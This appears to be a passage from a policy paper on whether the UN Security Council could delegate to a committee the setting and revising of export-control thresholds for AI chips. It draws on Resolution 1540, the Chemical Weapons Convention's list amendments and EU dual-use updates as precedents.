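All this applies to finished chips. Scher and Thiergart found that most ways to verify what a data centre is doing still need years of development, although on-site inspectors can often substitute for the missing technology. A committee that listed only chips would not need to verify this, but one that also listed clusters or training runs would need inspectors from the start. The sanctions committees never had inspectors with a right of entry.

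### Whether the Council may delegate the task

Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, is the closest precedent for a worldwide rule. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and to set up export controls on related materials. The order had no target country or end date.

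Several governments objected at the time that the Charter lets the Council respond to particular threats but not legislate for the world. India and Pakistan both argued this in the debate before the vote. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, whereas the Council can bind all 193 UN members with as few as nine votes. Defenders replied that Article 39 lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to peace and doesn't require the threat to come from a particular state or place. They also said the Council was filling an urgent gap, because existing treaties covered states but not terrorists. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution in the end. Governments have since tolerated it, and in 2022 the Council extended the mandate of the committee that oversees it to 2032.

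Practice has therefore weakened the general objection. The precedent covers less than a chip list would need, however, in two respects.

In 2004 the Council defined related materials as those covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or by national control lists, rather than writing its own list. It encouraged states that needed lists to develop them. The 1540 committee reviews what governments have done and helps them find assistance, but it cannot add an item or change a threshold. Where the Council has let a committee write binding lists, as for North Korea, the lists concerned one country.

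Resolution 1540 was also backed by three treaties, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and most governments had long accepted that nobody should spread these weapons. No treaty restricts AI chips, and most buyers use them for harmless work. The Security Council could legally order every country to license its trade in the chips if it first found that uncontrolled chips threaten the peace. Such an order would look much more like legislation than resolution 1540 did, and governments that resented it could make it fail by enforcing it badly.

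Letting a committee set the numbers also raises the narrower legal question of whether the Council can delegate that power. The Charter lets the Council create subsidiary bodies, and courts have accepted that it can delegate some of its powers to them. In a 2007 case about international forces in Kosovo, the European Court of Human Rights noted that the Council had kept ultimate authority by making the delegation explicit, defining its limits and requiring reports back. A chip committee could meet those conditions with a mandate such as "set the TPP threshold between 2,400 and 9,600", but not with a mandate to list "any hardware that makes AI dangerous", because the committee would then be deciding what the threat is.

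### Procedures that could mend the argument

A standing technical panel could supply the numbers. Governments would nominate chip engineers, as they now send experts to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the panel would propose thresholds and supervise the laboratories. It would be unlikely to do worse than the current committees, whose experts have included no specialist in computing hardware. The panel's end date would matter because of the veto. The North Korea panel needed regular renewal, so a single Russian veto closed it in 2024. If the Council created a panel with no end date, closing it would take a new decision, which any permanent member could veto.

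Adoption by silence would shorten the wait, but under the form committees already use, any member can stop a proposal. In the more useful version, a change takes effect unless enough members reject it. The Security Council has done this once for a sensitive matter. Since 2011, when the independent ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida sanctions list recommends removing a name, the name comes off after 60 days unless the committee agrees by consensus to keep it or a member takes the case to the Council.

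The Chemical Weapons Convention has a gentler procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. If the organisation's executive council recommends a change, it is adopted unless a member state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the matter goes to a conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority. The maximum periods add up to about fourteen months, including six before the change takes effect. Adding the Novichok nerve agents took about twenty months from the first proposal in October 2018. A chip procedure would have to be several times faster, which is possible in principle because reading a chip's datasheet takes less time than agreeing on how to list a family of toxic chemicals.

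The EU's experience is more encouraging. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists six updates to the EU dual-use list between September 2021 and December 2025, all by delegated act, the procedure the AI Act also sets for updating its training threshold. Each update appeared in the Official Journal 63 to 91 days after the Commission adopted it. The power lasts five years and then renews unless somebody opposes it. But EU governments share courts and a common market, and most of the updates copied decisions the supplier groups had already made, so the harder part, reaching agreement, had happened there.

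Letting a committee revise the numbers by majority vote, within limits fixed in advance, goes further, and it also has a UN precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a commission to pay compensation out of Iraq's oil revenue. The commission's governing body had the same fifteen members as the Council, but it decided most questions by nine votes, with no veto.

Aarne and Petrie consider the same choice for rules that would run inside chips. They argue that a voting majority could write a rule that slows the type of chip one country mostly uses, and that major powers would therefore insist on a veto in practice. Fixed limits on revisions reduce that danger, because a hostile majority could move a threshold only so far. The limits also strengthen the legal case for delegation, since the Council would have defined the delegated power exactly.

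The bounds on the committee's revisions would have to be wide and differ for each parameter. If the committee could at most double or halve a number before going back to the Council, a speed limit that followed the top chips would reach that bound in about 16 months, and a memory limit in about 32. A training limit that had to fall threefold a year would reach it in under eight months, which is another reason not to let a committee revise training limits.

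Automatic schedules shorten the wait for a revision because they need no vote. They suit changes that happen at a steady rate, such as the rising performance of ordinary gaming cards, but they don't address chips designed to get around the limits, because those are hard to predict. They work best as the default when the committee can't agree.

Aarne and Petrie suggest another default, in which every set of rules expires after a few months, all the major powers must sign a replacement, and a majority can extend the old rules in the meantime. Chips with expired rules would stop working, so everyone would have a reason to agree. On a control list, an expired entry would instead lift the controls on its chips, so the government that most disliked the list would only have to wait. The sample entry therefore keeps its old numbers in force until governments agree on new ones.

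These procedures can reduce how often the United States and China have to agree, but they don't give the two a common purpose. If the two governments agreed once on the formulas, the outer limits for each number and the laboratories they would accept, a majority could decide the rest for a few years at a time. The two would fight over the outer limits, because those determine how much either side could lose in a vote.
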